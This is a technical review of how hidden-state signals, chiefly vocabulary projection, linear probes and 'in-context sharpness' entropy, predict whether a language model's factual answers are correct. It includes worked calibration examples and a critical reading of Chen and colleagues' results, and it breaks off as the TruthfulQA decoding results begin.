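# Hidden-state confidence and in-context sharpness as predictors of answer correctness in large language models

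## Background: hidden states, output probabilities and how a confidence signal is scored

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Its answers to factual questions are usually fluent whether or not they are right, so readers can't judge well from the prose alone how far to trust them. While computing an answer, the network produces many intermediate values that the reader never sees. Some of these values differ, on average, between right and wrong answers, and a hidden-state confidence signal uses them to estimate correctness. In-context sharpness, one such signal, measures how strongly the internal activation for a candidate answer concentrates on a few words of the prompt rather than spreading across all of them.

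Researchers study these signals mostly for practical reasons. With a reliable probability that each answer is correct, a user could decide which answers to check, and a system could decline a question or pass it to a human expert. The current line of research goes back to 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*).

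### From a prompt to a probability

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 250,000 entries. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand of them), and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ updates the vector at position $i$ in two steps:

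$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = m_i^l + \text{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions, and the feedforward step (FFN) transforms each position on its own. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so each vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions so far. The vector $x_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 640 hidden states.

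Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Beats Music is owned by". The hidden state at "Music" depends only on "Beats Music", so it can't reflect the later words about ownership. If that state already favours the token "Apple", the model has linked the company with Apple regardless of how the prompt continues.

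At the last position $T$, after the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives every token a raw score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$z = W x_T^L, \qquad P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Most models also normalise the hidden state just before this multiplication. The decoding procedure then takes the most probable token or draws one at random, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. When it draws at random, it first divides the logits by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and higher values flatten it.

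Output probabilities measure how likely a certain token is to come next, not how likely an answer is to be true. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" can both correctly answer the same question, but the model divides its probability among these and every other acceptable wording, so a low probability for one phrasing may only mean that there were many good ones.

### Vocabulary projection and linear probes

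Nothing in the arithmetic restricts $W$ to the final layer. Vocabulary projection applies it to an intermediate hidden state, as if the model had skipped all its remaining layers, to see which tokens that state favours. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 under the name "logit lens". Chen and colleagues use it to define an activation score for a candidate token $v$ at prompt position $i$:

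$$s(i,v) = \text{softmax}(W x_i^l)_v$$

In the example above, $s(i,v)$ with $i$ at "Music" and $v$ = "Apple" measures how strongly "Beats Music" alone points to "Apple" at layer $l$. Chen and colleagues then summarise a candidate's scores over the whole prompt as their contextual entropy, which is low when activation is sharp.

The projection takes little compute and needs no training, but it relies on middle layers encoding tokens in the same format as the last one, which they don't in some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for two model families, BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, the top token under projection was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the projection was also systematically biased towards some vocabulary items. Its average token distribution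 differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final outputs of the 160-million and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens, which they proposed as a remedy, applies a learned linear correction to each layer before $W$. Because a layer may hold the association in a form that $W$ doesn't pick up, a low activation score is weaker evidence than a high one.

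There is some evidence that projections carry information the output lacks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which the projections contained facts that the model had explicit instructions not to reveal.

A linear probe takes a different approach. Instead of reusing $W$, a researcher learns a new set of weights from examples with known labels. For a correctness probe the label is whether the model's answer was right, and the usual form is logistic regression on a single hidden state $h$:

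$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ define one direction in the space of hidden states, $b$ shifts the threshold, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a common size for models of seven or eight billion parameters, the probe has 4,097 parameters. The language model's weights stay frozen. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let the model answer a set of questions freely, mark each answer against a reference, save the hidden states, train one probe per layer and token position, and keep the layer that does best on held-out validation data. They found that the choice of token matters a good deal. Other probes combine many tokens. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) test probes that average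 the hidden states of a whole reasoning trace, or weight them by learned attention.

Projection shows which tokens a hidden state favours, without using any labels for correctness. A probe is trained on such labels, which makes it more powerful but harder to interpret. It may pick up anything that correlates with correctness in its training data, such as the topic of the question. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a highly accurate probe shows only a correlation between hidden states and labels, and gives no evidence that the model uses the information. One common check is to train the same kind of probe on randomised labels, to see how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn.

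### Where a confidence estimate can come from

Most ways of estimating confidence use the model's output and don't need its hidden states. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups these output signals into token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence.

To score a multi-token answer by its token probabilities, one has to combine them into a single value. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.45, a geometric mean of about 0.67 and a minimum of 0.5, and published work uses all three measures. Measuring agreement between samples means asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers match. This requires many runs and can mislead when a question has several good answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that on programming problems, the spread of a model's samples became a worse guide to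 correctness as models grew, because larger models wrote more varied correct solutions.

Stated confidence is the probability that a model gives in words when asked. Users can get it even from a model behind a commercial interface that hides its internals, but it depends on how they ask. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence. It also notes that raw token probabilities may lose calibration during alignment tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

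An answer's token probability depends on the text that precedes it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this on five open models and four question-answering datasets, holding each answer and its correctness label fixed and changing only the text before the answer. When that text was the question alone, token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.568, on the scale defined below). When it was the prompt that had produced the answer, the AUROC was 0.757. Stated confidence scored 0.702 on the same answers, so whether it beat token probability depended on the context. A hidden-state method that outperforms token probability may therefore have been compared with a badly measured version of it.

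### How to score a confidence signal

Suppose a signal gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and someone has marked each answer as right or wrong. One thing to measure is discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate the two groups. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but it has a simpler reading: it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

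$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i\,\text{right}} \; \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$ for every $p$: of all answers with a score of 0.8, 80 per cent should be right. No finite dataset has enough answers at each exact score to check this, so in practice one sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers there. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps:

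$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared distance between each score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both poor discrimination and poor calibration raise it.

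An example with five answers shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, only the pair 0.4 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6. Mean confidence is 0.6, which matches the accuracy of three in five. Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged but lowers mean confidence to 0.3, while accuracy is still 0.6. Giving all five answers a score of 0.6 keeps mean confidence equal to accuracy but lowers the AUROC to 0.5, because the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

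| Scores | AUROC | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Halved | 0.83 | −0.3 | 0.287 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

The example also shows that ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With a single bin, ECE is 0 for the original scores and 0.3 for the halved ones, as expected. With ten equal-width bins, it is 0.36 for the original scores and 0.34 for the halved ones. These ten-bin values are useless because each occupied bin holds only one or two of the five answers. Papers also draw the bins differently. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of predictions. The choice may matter less on datasets of reasonable size. When Kim and Kang swapped one ECE estimator for another, the difference between their two confidence signals changed by at most 0.027.

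Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Some labelled answers would be enough to show that the halved scores are too low and should be doubled. Platt scaling generalises this correction by fitting $\sigma(az + b)$ to held-out labelled answers, where $z$ is the raw score. The labels must come from the same kind of questions, and a change in the share of correct answers can make the scores poorly calibrated again. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot fix ranking errors, so the 0.4 would stay below the 0.7.

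AUROC measures whether right answers tend to score above wrong ones. Calibration is whether the scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 70 per cent of answers scored 0.7 are right. A signal can do well on one and badly on the other, so each needs separate evidence. Neither measures incremental value, which is how much adding hidden states to the output-side signals improves prediction. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 adds little if token probabilities already give 0.85 and the two make the same mistakes, and a weaker probe can add more if its mistakes fall on different questions.

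### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues studied four models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly always before any assistant training. They first found that the largest models' probabilities over the lettered options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, provided the prompt listed the options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. A model with assistant training looked badly miscalibrated, though raising the temperature to 2.5 mostly fixed this on three tests.

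They then had the model grade its own answers. They showed it a question and its answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and called the probability it gave to (A) P(True). This is an output-side signal because it doesn't use hidden states directly. With a fixed prompt containing six hand-written examples, P(True) on the 52-billion-parameter model noticeably separated right from wrong answers, but the values were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50 per cent. Using more examples, drawn from the same task as the question, mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC, the same split as in the five-answer example. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped, more on short answers than on long ones such as code.

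P(IK), the probability that "I know", is closer to a correctness probe. An extra output attached to the model produces it at the last token of the question, before the model generates an answer. To train it, the researchers drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1. A question with 20 correct answers entered the training data 20 times with the label "known" and 10 times with the label "unknown". Because they trained the whole network along with the new output, the results show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that a linear probe could have extracted this prediction from the model's original hidden states.

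The target of P(IK) is also a property of the question, not of any one answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, later distinguished the two as capability calibration and response calibration. If a model gets a question right two times in three, the ideal question-level score is 2/3. Judged against individual answers, which are each either right or wrong, that prediction has an expected Brier score of 2/9, or about 0.22, entirely because of the randomness of sampling. A signal taken before the answer can't remove this part of the error, but one taken afterwards might.

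Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset alone and then on four tasks together. They tested the 52-billion-parameter version on five tasks. They counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
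| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing word in a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K, in neither training set) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

When trained only on trivia, P(IK) ranked trivia questions well and was well calibrated on them, but it transferred only partly to other tasks. Its ranking was more accurate on arithmetic than on trivia, yet its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the version trained on all four tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, P(IK) scores were mostly too low, and on LAMBADA they were low for nearly every question.

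P(IK) also changed with the context, though the model had not been trained for this. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18 per cent. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78 per cent.

These results leave open whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is for models in general. To investigate, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On questions that only A could answer, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B could answer, B's was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model scored higher where it had the knowledge, but only by about six percentage points. They also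 trained each model to predict the other's successes. B was better than A at predicting B's successes (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), while the two were equally good at predicting A's. Some of the signal was therefore specific to the model, but much of it could have reflected general difficulty, which an outside reader might estimate from the question text alone. Kadavath and colleagues also tested sample loss and answer entropy as rival scores, but they did not combine them with P(IK) in one predictor, so they did not establish whether P(IK) improves prediction beyond those scores.

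## Observed link between in-context sharpness and correct answers

Chen and colleagues looked for a signal that, unlike P(IK), needs neither labelled answers nor a retrained network. They compared the vocabulary projections of prompts the model went on to answer correctly with those of prompts it didn't.

The test model was Llama-2-chat-7B, a Meta chat model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers. The questions came from COUNTERFACT, a dataset of short factual statements for a model to complete. Each statement comes with a true answer, a false answer that the dataset's makers constructed, and labels for its subject, relation and object. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the object is Apple.

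### Activation at the subject

The method builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which traced how a model gets from a subject to one of its attributes. The researchers projected the hidden state at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 COUNTERFACT statements for each. They chose the last token because the subject's earlier tokens can't attend to its whole name. In GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

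To measure this more systematically, Geva and colleagues collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and counted how many of the top 50 projected tokens were among them. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Before the first layer, even the best of a subject's token vectors averaged only 19 per cent in GPT-2 and 29 per cent in GPT-J, so the layers add a good deal of subject-related material at that position. But they kept only statements that the model completed correctly, so we can't tell from their data whether wrong answers look different.

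Chen and colleagues added that comparison. They had Llama-2-chat-7B complete a statement, took the hidden state of the subject's last token after layer 26, and used it to compute an activation score for every token in the vocabulary. They counted the answer as activated if the generated token ranked among the top 50.

This is a strict test of rank, since the top 50 tokens are only 0.16 per cent of Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, but a token can pass it with a low score. The scores at one position sum to one, so the token in 50th place scores at most 0.02, and often far less.

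The test used two sets of answers. For the first, Raw-CFT, the model completed 1,000 sampled statements, and its completions were judged by hand. Of these, 636 were set aside as irrelevant, such as "a popular tourist destination" for "The twin city of Boston is". The second set, GF-CFT, needed no hand-judging because it contains only completions that exactly match either the true answer or the constructed false one.

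| Set and activation | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-CFT, activated | 226 | 21 | 91.5% |
| Raw-CFT, not activated | 52 | 66 | 44.1% |
| GF-CFT, activated | 441 | 120 | 78.6% |
| GF-CFT, not activated | 259 | 205 | 55.8% |

Chen and colleagues report that 81.3 per cent of correct answers in Raw-CFT were activated, compared with 24.1 per cent of incorrect ones. In GF-CFT, the figures were 63.0 and 36.9 per cent.

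A user knows whether an answer was activated but not whether it is correct, so the share of correct answers within each activation group matters more. In Raw-CFT, 226 of 247 activated answers were correct, compared with 52 of 118 unactivated ones. Keeping only the activated answers would raise accuracy from 76 to 91.5 per cent, but it would discard about a third of all answers, nearly half of them correct. Because the samples are small, the underlying shares could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 94 per cent for activated answers and from 35 to 53 per cent for unactivated ones.

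The row percentages also depend on the overall share of correct answers. If only half the answers had been correct and the activation rates had stayed the same, 77 per cent of activated answers would have been correct in Raw-CFT and 63 per cent in GF-CFT. The GF-CFT percentages are particularly hard to apply to real use because the researchers fixed the mix of right and wrong answers when they built the set. Raw-CFT is closer to what a user would see, but it also leaves out the irrelevant completions, which made up most of the model's output.

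The paper is inconsistent about the GF-CFT counts. Its table has 700 correct and 325 incorrect answers, while its appendix gives 325 correct and 700 incorrect. If the appendix were right and the table's columns were swapped, activation would be more common among wrong answers in this set, which would reverse the finding. A slip in the appendix seems much more likely. According to the appendix, the researchers took all 325 cases of one kind and a random 700 of the other, and a model should produce one particular constructed falsehood less often than the truth. The ranking results on the same set, given below, also agree with the table. (For Raw-CFT the appendix has 364 answers and the table 365, which makes no practical difference.)

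The subject's hidden state can't reflect later words, so activation there measures only the link between subject and answer, not whether the answer fits the relation. In one of the paper's examples, "Fabrizio Spada passed away in", the true answer is "Rome", and its score at "Spada" would be the same if the sentence continued "was born in". An Italian-sounding name might also raise the score for "Rome" even if the model had learned nothing about this person. Wrong answers with a strong link to the subject, studied as associated hallucinations in later causal experiments, should pass the top-50 test. Some of the 21 activated errors in Raw-CFT may be among them.

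### Contextual entropy

The subject test requires labels marking the subject, which ordinary prompts lack. Chen and colleagues therefore computed the activation score at every prompt token. In the Spada example, they compared "Rome" with the constructed false answer "Manila". Around layer 26, "Rome" was activated strongly at some positions and weakly at others, while "Manila" became active only just before the output.

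To turn this pattern into a number, they first convert a candidate's activation scores over the $t$ prompt tokens into weights that sum to one:

$$\tilde P(i \mid v) = \frac{e^{s(i,v)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{t} e^{s(m,v)}}$$

The contextual entropy of candidate $v$ is then

$$E(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \tilde P(i \mid v)\, \log \tilde P(i \mid v)$$

Entropy is highest, at $\log t$, when all positions have equal weight, and it falls as the weights become uneven.

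Take a prompt of ten tokens and a candidate with an activation score of 0.9 at one token and 0 at the other nine. This is about as sharp as a pattern can be. The exponential turns 0.9 into 2.46 and each 0 into 1, so the total is 11.46. The activated token gets a weight of 2.46/11.46, or 0.215, and each of the others gets 0.087. With natural logarithms the entropy is

$$E = -0.215 \log 0.215 - 9 \times 0.087 \log 0.087 \approx 2.246$$

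The calculation uses unrounded weights. The maximum for ten tokens is $\log 10 \approx 2.303$, so an almost perfectly concentrated candidate differs from a flat one by only 0.057.

The range is so narrow because the formula applies softmax twice. The first softmax, over the vocabulary, produces activation scores between 0 and 1. The second, over prompt positions, exponentiates those scores. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, no position can get more than about 2.72 times the weight of another. Softmax is usually applied to logits, which can differ by ten or more, and a difference of ten makes one weight about 22,000 times the other.

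A few more patterns, worked out from the same formula, show how it behaves.

| Prompt tokens | Activation scores | Entropy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 at one token, 0 elsewhere | 2.246 | 2.303 |
| 10 | 0.1 at one token, 0 elsewhere | 2.302 | 2.303 |
| 10 | 0.9 at every token | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 10 | 0.9 at three tokens, 0 elsewhere | 2.204 | 2.303 |
| 20 | 0.9 at one token, 0 elsewhere | 2.963 | 2.996 |

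The first two candidates are equally concentrated, since each is activated at a single token, but the weaker one is almost indistinguishable from a flat pattern. For small scores, the entropy is approximately

$$E(v) \approx \log t - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_i\big(s(i,v)\big)$$

where the variance is taken over prompt positions. A candidate therefore needs activation that is both strong and uneven to get a low entropy. A token that barely makes the top 50 at the subject, with a score of 0.02 or less, hardly changes the entropy at all. The top-50 test and contextual entropy can thus disagree about the same answer, even though the second was meant to extend the first.

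The fourth row is odder, because activation at three tokens gives a lower entropy than activation at one, although a single peak seems sharper. With ten tokens, the lowest value the formula can produce is about 2.180, for a candidate with a score of 1 at three positions and 0 at the rest. This may not matter much in practice, since few real candidates are likely to be that strongly activated at several positions, but the printed formula is still only a rough measure of concentration.

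Prompt length is a bigger practical problem. The sharply activated candidate on the 20-token prompt has an entropy of 2.963, well above the 2.303 of a flat candidate on the ten-token prompt. Doubling the length adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the maximum, more than five times the range available on a ten-token prompt. Raw values are comparable between candidates for the same prompt, where $t$ is the same. Comparing across prompts would require at least subtracting $\log t$, and even then the range shrinks as prompts get longer (0.033 below the maximum in the last row, against 0.057 in the first). Chen and colleagues report no such correction.

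It is also not quite certain which version of the entropy produced the published results. Chen and colleagues write that they used softmax for generating text but L2 normalisation for their plots, because it separates the tokens more clearly. L2 normalisation divides each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores, and it would give the first candidate in the table an entropy of 0. Their entropy histograms have an axis from 0 to 2.5, a much wider span than the softmax formula allows at ordinary prompt lengths, so the AUROCs printed on them may belong to the L2 version, though they say the general trend holds for both.

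The paper's pseudocode differs again, computing the entropy directly from the activation scores without scaling them to sum to one. A candidate with no activation anywhere would then have an entropy of 0 and rank as the sharpest possible, so the pseudocode is presumably shorthand for the printed formula. The README of the released code, hkust-nlp's *Activation_Decoding*, lists layer and weight settings but doesn't give the formula.

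### Not the same as a confident next-token prediction

Some later papers describe this signal in terms of logits. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding as "sharp in-context logits" indicating a higher chance of a correct answer. The term is imprecise because the activation score is a projected probability, which has already been through a softmax. If the second softmax took raw logits instead of these probabilities, one strongly activated position could get nearly all the weight, and the entropy could be close to 0.

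In-context sharpness differs from the sharpness of a next-token distribution. Contextual entropy compares one token's activation across many positions, whereas the next-token distribution compares many tokens at one position. A model could give "Rome" a 95 per cent chance of coming next even if "Rome" had hardly any activation earlier in the prompt, for instance because the later layers at the last position mostly determined the prediction. The subject's name could also sharply activate two competing answers, which then split the output probability.

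Wu and colleagues use a third kind of entropy. They follow one candidate at one position through the model's upper layers and measure how unevenly its projected probability is spread across them. They divide each probability by the sum over layers, with no second softmax, so the entropy can range from 0 to the logarithm of the number of layers. In the Llama-2-7B example they plot, the probabilities of names and other factual candidates rose steeply from a low value in the upper layers, while those of other candidates rose more gently. Low entropy therefore means that a candidate's probability rose suddenly across the layers, but it doesn't show which prompt words activated the candidate.

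### How well entropy separates right from wrong

On GF-CFT, contextual entropy separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.75 at layer 26 and 0.76 at layer 28. Chen and colleagues describe the entropy of true answers as consistently lower, but at an AUROC of 0.76, the false answer has the lower entropy in about a quarter of pairs of one true and one false answer. They give no corresponding AUROC for Raw-CFT.

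They then tested whether entropy adds anything to the model's output probability. They multiplied each token's probability $P(v)$ by a factor that shrinks as the entropy grows:

$$P'(v) \propto e^{-\lambda E(v)}\, P(v)$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0 leaves the probability unchanged. The same adjustment later became the basis of Activation Decoding, a text-generation method. The researchers compared the adjusted probability with four other scores: the plain token probability of the answer, the model's assessment of its own answer, the activation score at the subject alone, and the token probability adjusted by DoLa, a method that contrasts the final layer with an earlier one.

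| Score | AUROC, GF-CFT | AUROC, Raw-CFT |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.668 | 0.615 |
| Token probability | 0.708 | 0.721 |
| Token probability with DoLa | 0.690 | 0.723 |
| Activation at the subject | 0.716 | 0.732 |
| Token probability with entropy | 0.727 | 0.742 |

The combined score had the highest AUROC on both sets, beating plain token probability by 0.019 on GF-CFT and 0.021 on Raw-CFT. Chen and colleagues report a gain of at least 2 points (0.02), which slightly overstates the GF-CFT result.

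This is a small test of incremental value, which Kadavath and colleagues didn't provide for P(IK). The result is positive, but the gain is small enough that chance matters. By a standard approximation, the AUROCs for the combined score have standard errors of about 1.6 points on GF-CFT and 2.7 on Raw-CFT. The error on the gain should be smaller, since both scores were tested on the same answers, but the paper reports no interval for it. The paper also doesn't state which $\lambda$ it used here.

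Most of the benefit may come from the subject. Its activation score alone did better than token probability on both sets and was about one point below the combined score. Chen and colleagues didn't test subject activation together with token probability, so the results don't show whether using the other prompt tokens helps. Entropy's main advantage over the subject score may be that it doesn't need labelled subjects.

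The crude top-50 test provides another comparison. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC can be calculated from the two activation rates:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{rate among correct} - \text{rate among incorrect})$$

For Raw-CFT this gives ½ × (1 + 0.813 − 0.241), or 0.786, higher than any of the five scores in the table. For GF-CFT it gives 0.630, lower than all five. The best way to summarise activation thus seems to depend heavily on how one collects the wrong answers, so it is hard to conclude much from a lead of one or two points for any of these scores.

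Entropy alone also appears to do better on GF-CFT (0.75 to 0.76) than entropy combined with token probability (0.727). The combined score used layer 27, though, while the entropy-only tests used layers 26 and 28, and the normalisation may also have differed, so these results don't establish that adding token probability makes the ranking worse.

### How far the finding reaches

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constructed falsehoods in GF-CFT don't represent the variety of mistakes a model makes, and that Raw-CFT is the better guide to its actual behaviour. The Spada example is even further from a real error, since the model answered correctly and the dataset supplied "Manila" only as a comparison. For a user, the difficult case is a wrong answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Such answers should on average be harder to tell from the truth than wrong answers supplied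 by a dataset.

In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) tested an overlapping set of models, Llama-2-chat-7B and two related ones, on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. They presented each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, both supplied by the benchmark. They then measured how far the last hidden state moved from its value at the end of the question, and found that correct answers moved it more on average. This is independent evidence that hidden states respond differently to true and false text. The same caveat applies, however, because the result doesn't establish that a model's own mistakes produce the same difference.

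Raw-CFT avoids this problem, but only 87 of its answers are wrong, and all of them are short completions of simple factual statements. Even these short answers can span several tokens. Geva and colleagues mention "Wash" as the first fragment of "Washington", and a fragment like that could be activated because of an unrelated word that starts the same way. With longer answers, researchers would also have to choose which tokens to score.

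Chen and colleagues picked layer 26 after noticing that deep layers showed more activation, so hindsight may have influenced the choice. They report that their conclusions held across layers 26 to 30 in preliminary experiments. This is reassuring about nearby layers of the same model, but it isn't a test on new data with the layer fixed beforehand. For question answering, the README gives layer 26 as the 7B model's setting for datasets on which it wasn't tuned, but layer 32, the last one, after tuning on each of three datasets.

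At layer 32, the projection is the model's ordinary output at each prompt position. The activation score of "Apple" at "Music" is the probability that the model would write "Apple" next if the prompt stopped after "Beats Music". Anyone with access to the output probabilities at every prompt position could compute this score without hidden states. So at least in that setting, the signal comes from the model's outputs, at positions people don't usually examine.

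Evidence from other models is mixed and mostly indirect. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) projected the hidden states of several models on TruthfulQA and plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers layer by layer. In the four models they highlight (Llama 7B, Llama-3 8B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B), both probabilities stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer. In the Spada example, by contrast, the false answer appeared later than the true one. The plots don't compare prompt positions, so they don't contradict the entropy results, but they are a reason to be careful about generalising from one model.

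Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) report results in *LLM Microscope* that are more encouraging for vocabulary projection in general. They trained a classifier on projection features such as the entropy of the projected distribution over the vocabulary and the rank of the generated token at each layer. On trivia questions, it predicted the correctness of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers with 77.6 per cent accuracy, against 62.1 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome and 63.4 per cent for the model's stated confidence. It beat guessing the more common outcome on all six models tested, by between 4 and 19 percentage points. For Llama-3-8B, though, stated confidence did slightly better, at 78.9 against 78.2 per cent. The classifier's features describe how a prediction develops through the layers, and unlike contextual entropy, it had to be trained on labelled answers. In-context sharpness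 itself would therefore have to be tested separately on newer models.

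## Decoding experiments that favour answers with sharp in-context activation

If correct answers tend to have sharper activation, then pushing a model towards sharply activated tokens might make it answer correctly more often. Chen and colleagues tested this with Activation Decoding, which applies their entropy-adjusted probability to every token the model writes. It changes only which token comes next and, unlike steering methods, does not edit the hidden states.

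### How large the adjustment is

Before the model writes anything, the method uses the prompt's hidden states at one layer to compute the contextual entropy $E(v)$ of every token in the vocabulary (32,000 tokens for Llama 2). At each step of the answer, the method keeps only the tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's, so that the adjustment can't promote an implausible token. It then multiplies each remaining probability by the factor $e^{-\lambda E(v)}$ from the earlier AUROC test and rescales the results to sum to one. The model writes the token with the highest adjusted probability, whereas ordinary greedy decoding picks the token with the highest unadjusted probability.

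Chen and colleagues compute the entropies from the prompt alone, to keep early mistakes in an answer from affecting later tokens. Each token's penalty therefore stays the same throughout the answer. In their example, greedy decoding answers a question about hyposmia, a reduced sense of smell, with "Hearing". The word "Hyposmia" in the prompt strongly activates "Smell", so "Smell" gets a smaller penalty and scores higher than "Hearing".

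The adjustment multiplies the odds between two tokens by $e^{\lambda \Delta E}$, where $\Delta E$ is the difference in their entropies. In the earlier ten-token example, the entropies of an almost perfectly concentrated candidate and a flat one differed by 0.057. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the multiplier is $e^{0.0285} \approx 1.03$, so a token with a probability of 0.40 would overtake a rival at 0.41 but not one at 0.42.

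Longer prompts don't help much. Because of the second softmax, two candidates can never differ by more than about 0.123, which limits the shift to 6 per cent at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 13 per cent at $\lambda = 1$. For the runs with one $\lambda$ per model across all tasks, Chen and colleagues chose 0.5 for the 7B model, 0.8 for 13B and 1 for 70B. By the printed formula, the penalty can change the choice between closely matched candidates but can't correct a mistake that the model strongly favours.

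### TruthfulQA: fewer refusals, more false answers

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and compared it with greedy decoding and DoLa. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, then subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from those of the final layer. This favours tokens whose probability rises between the two layers.

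Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each answer to the open-ended TruthfulQA questions was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is the share of answers that were both truthful and informative ("both") divided by the share that were informative.

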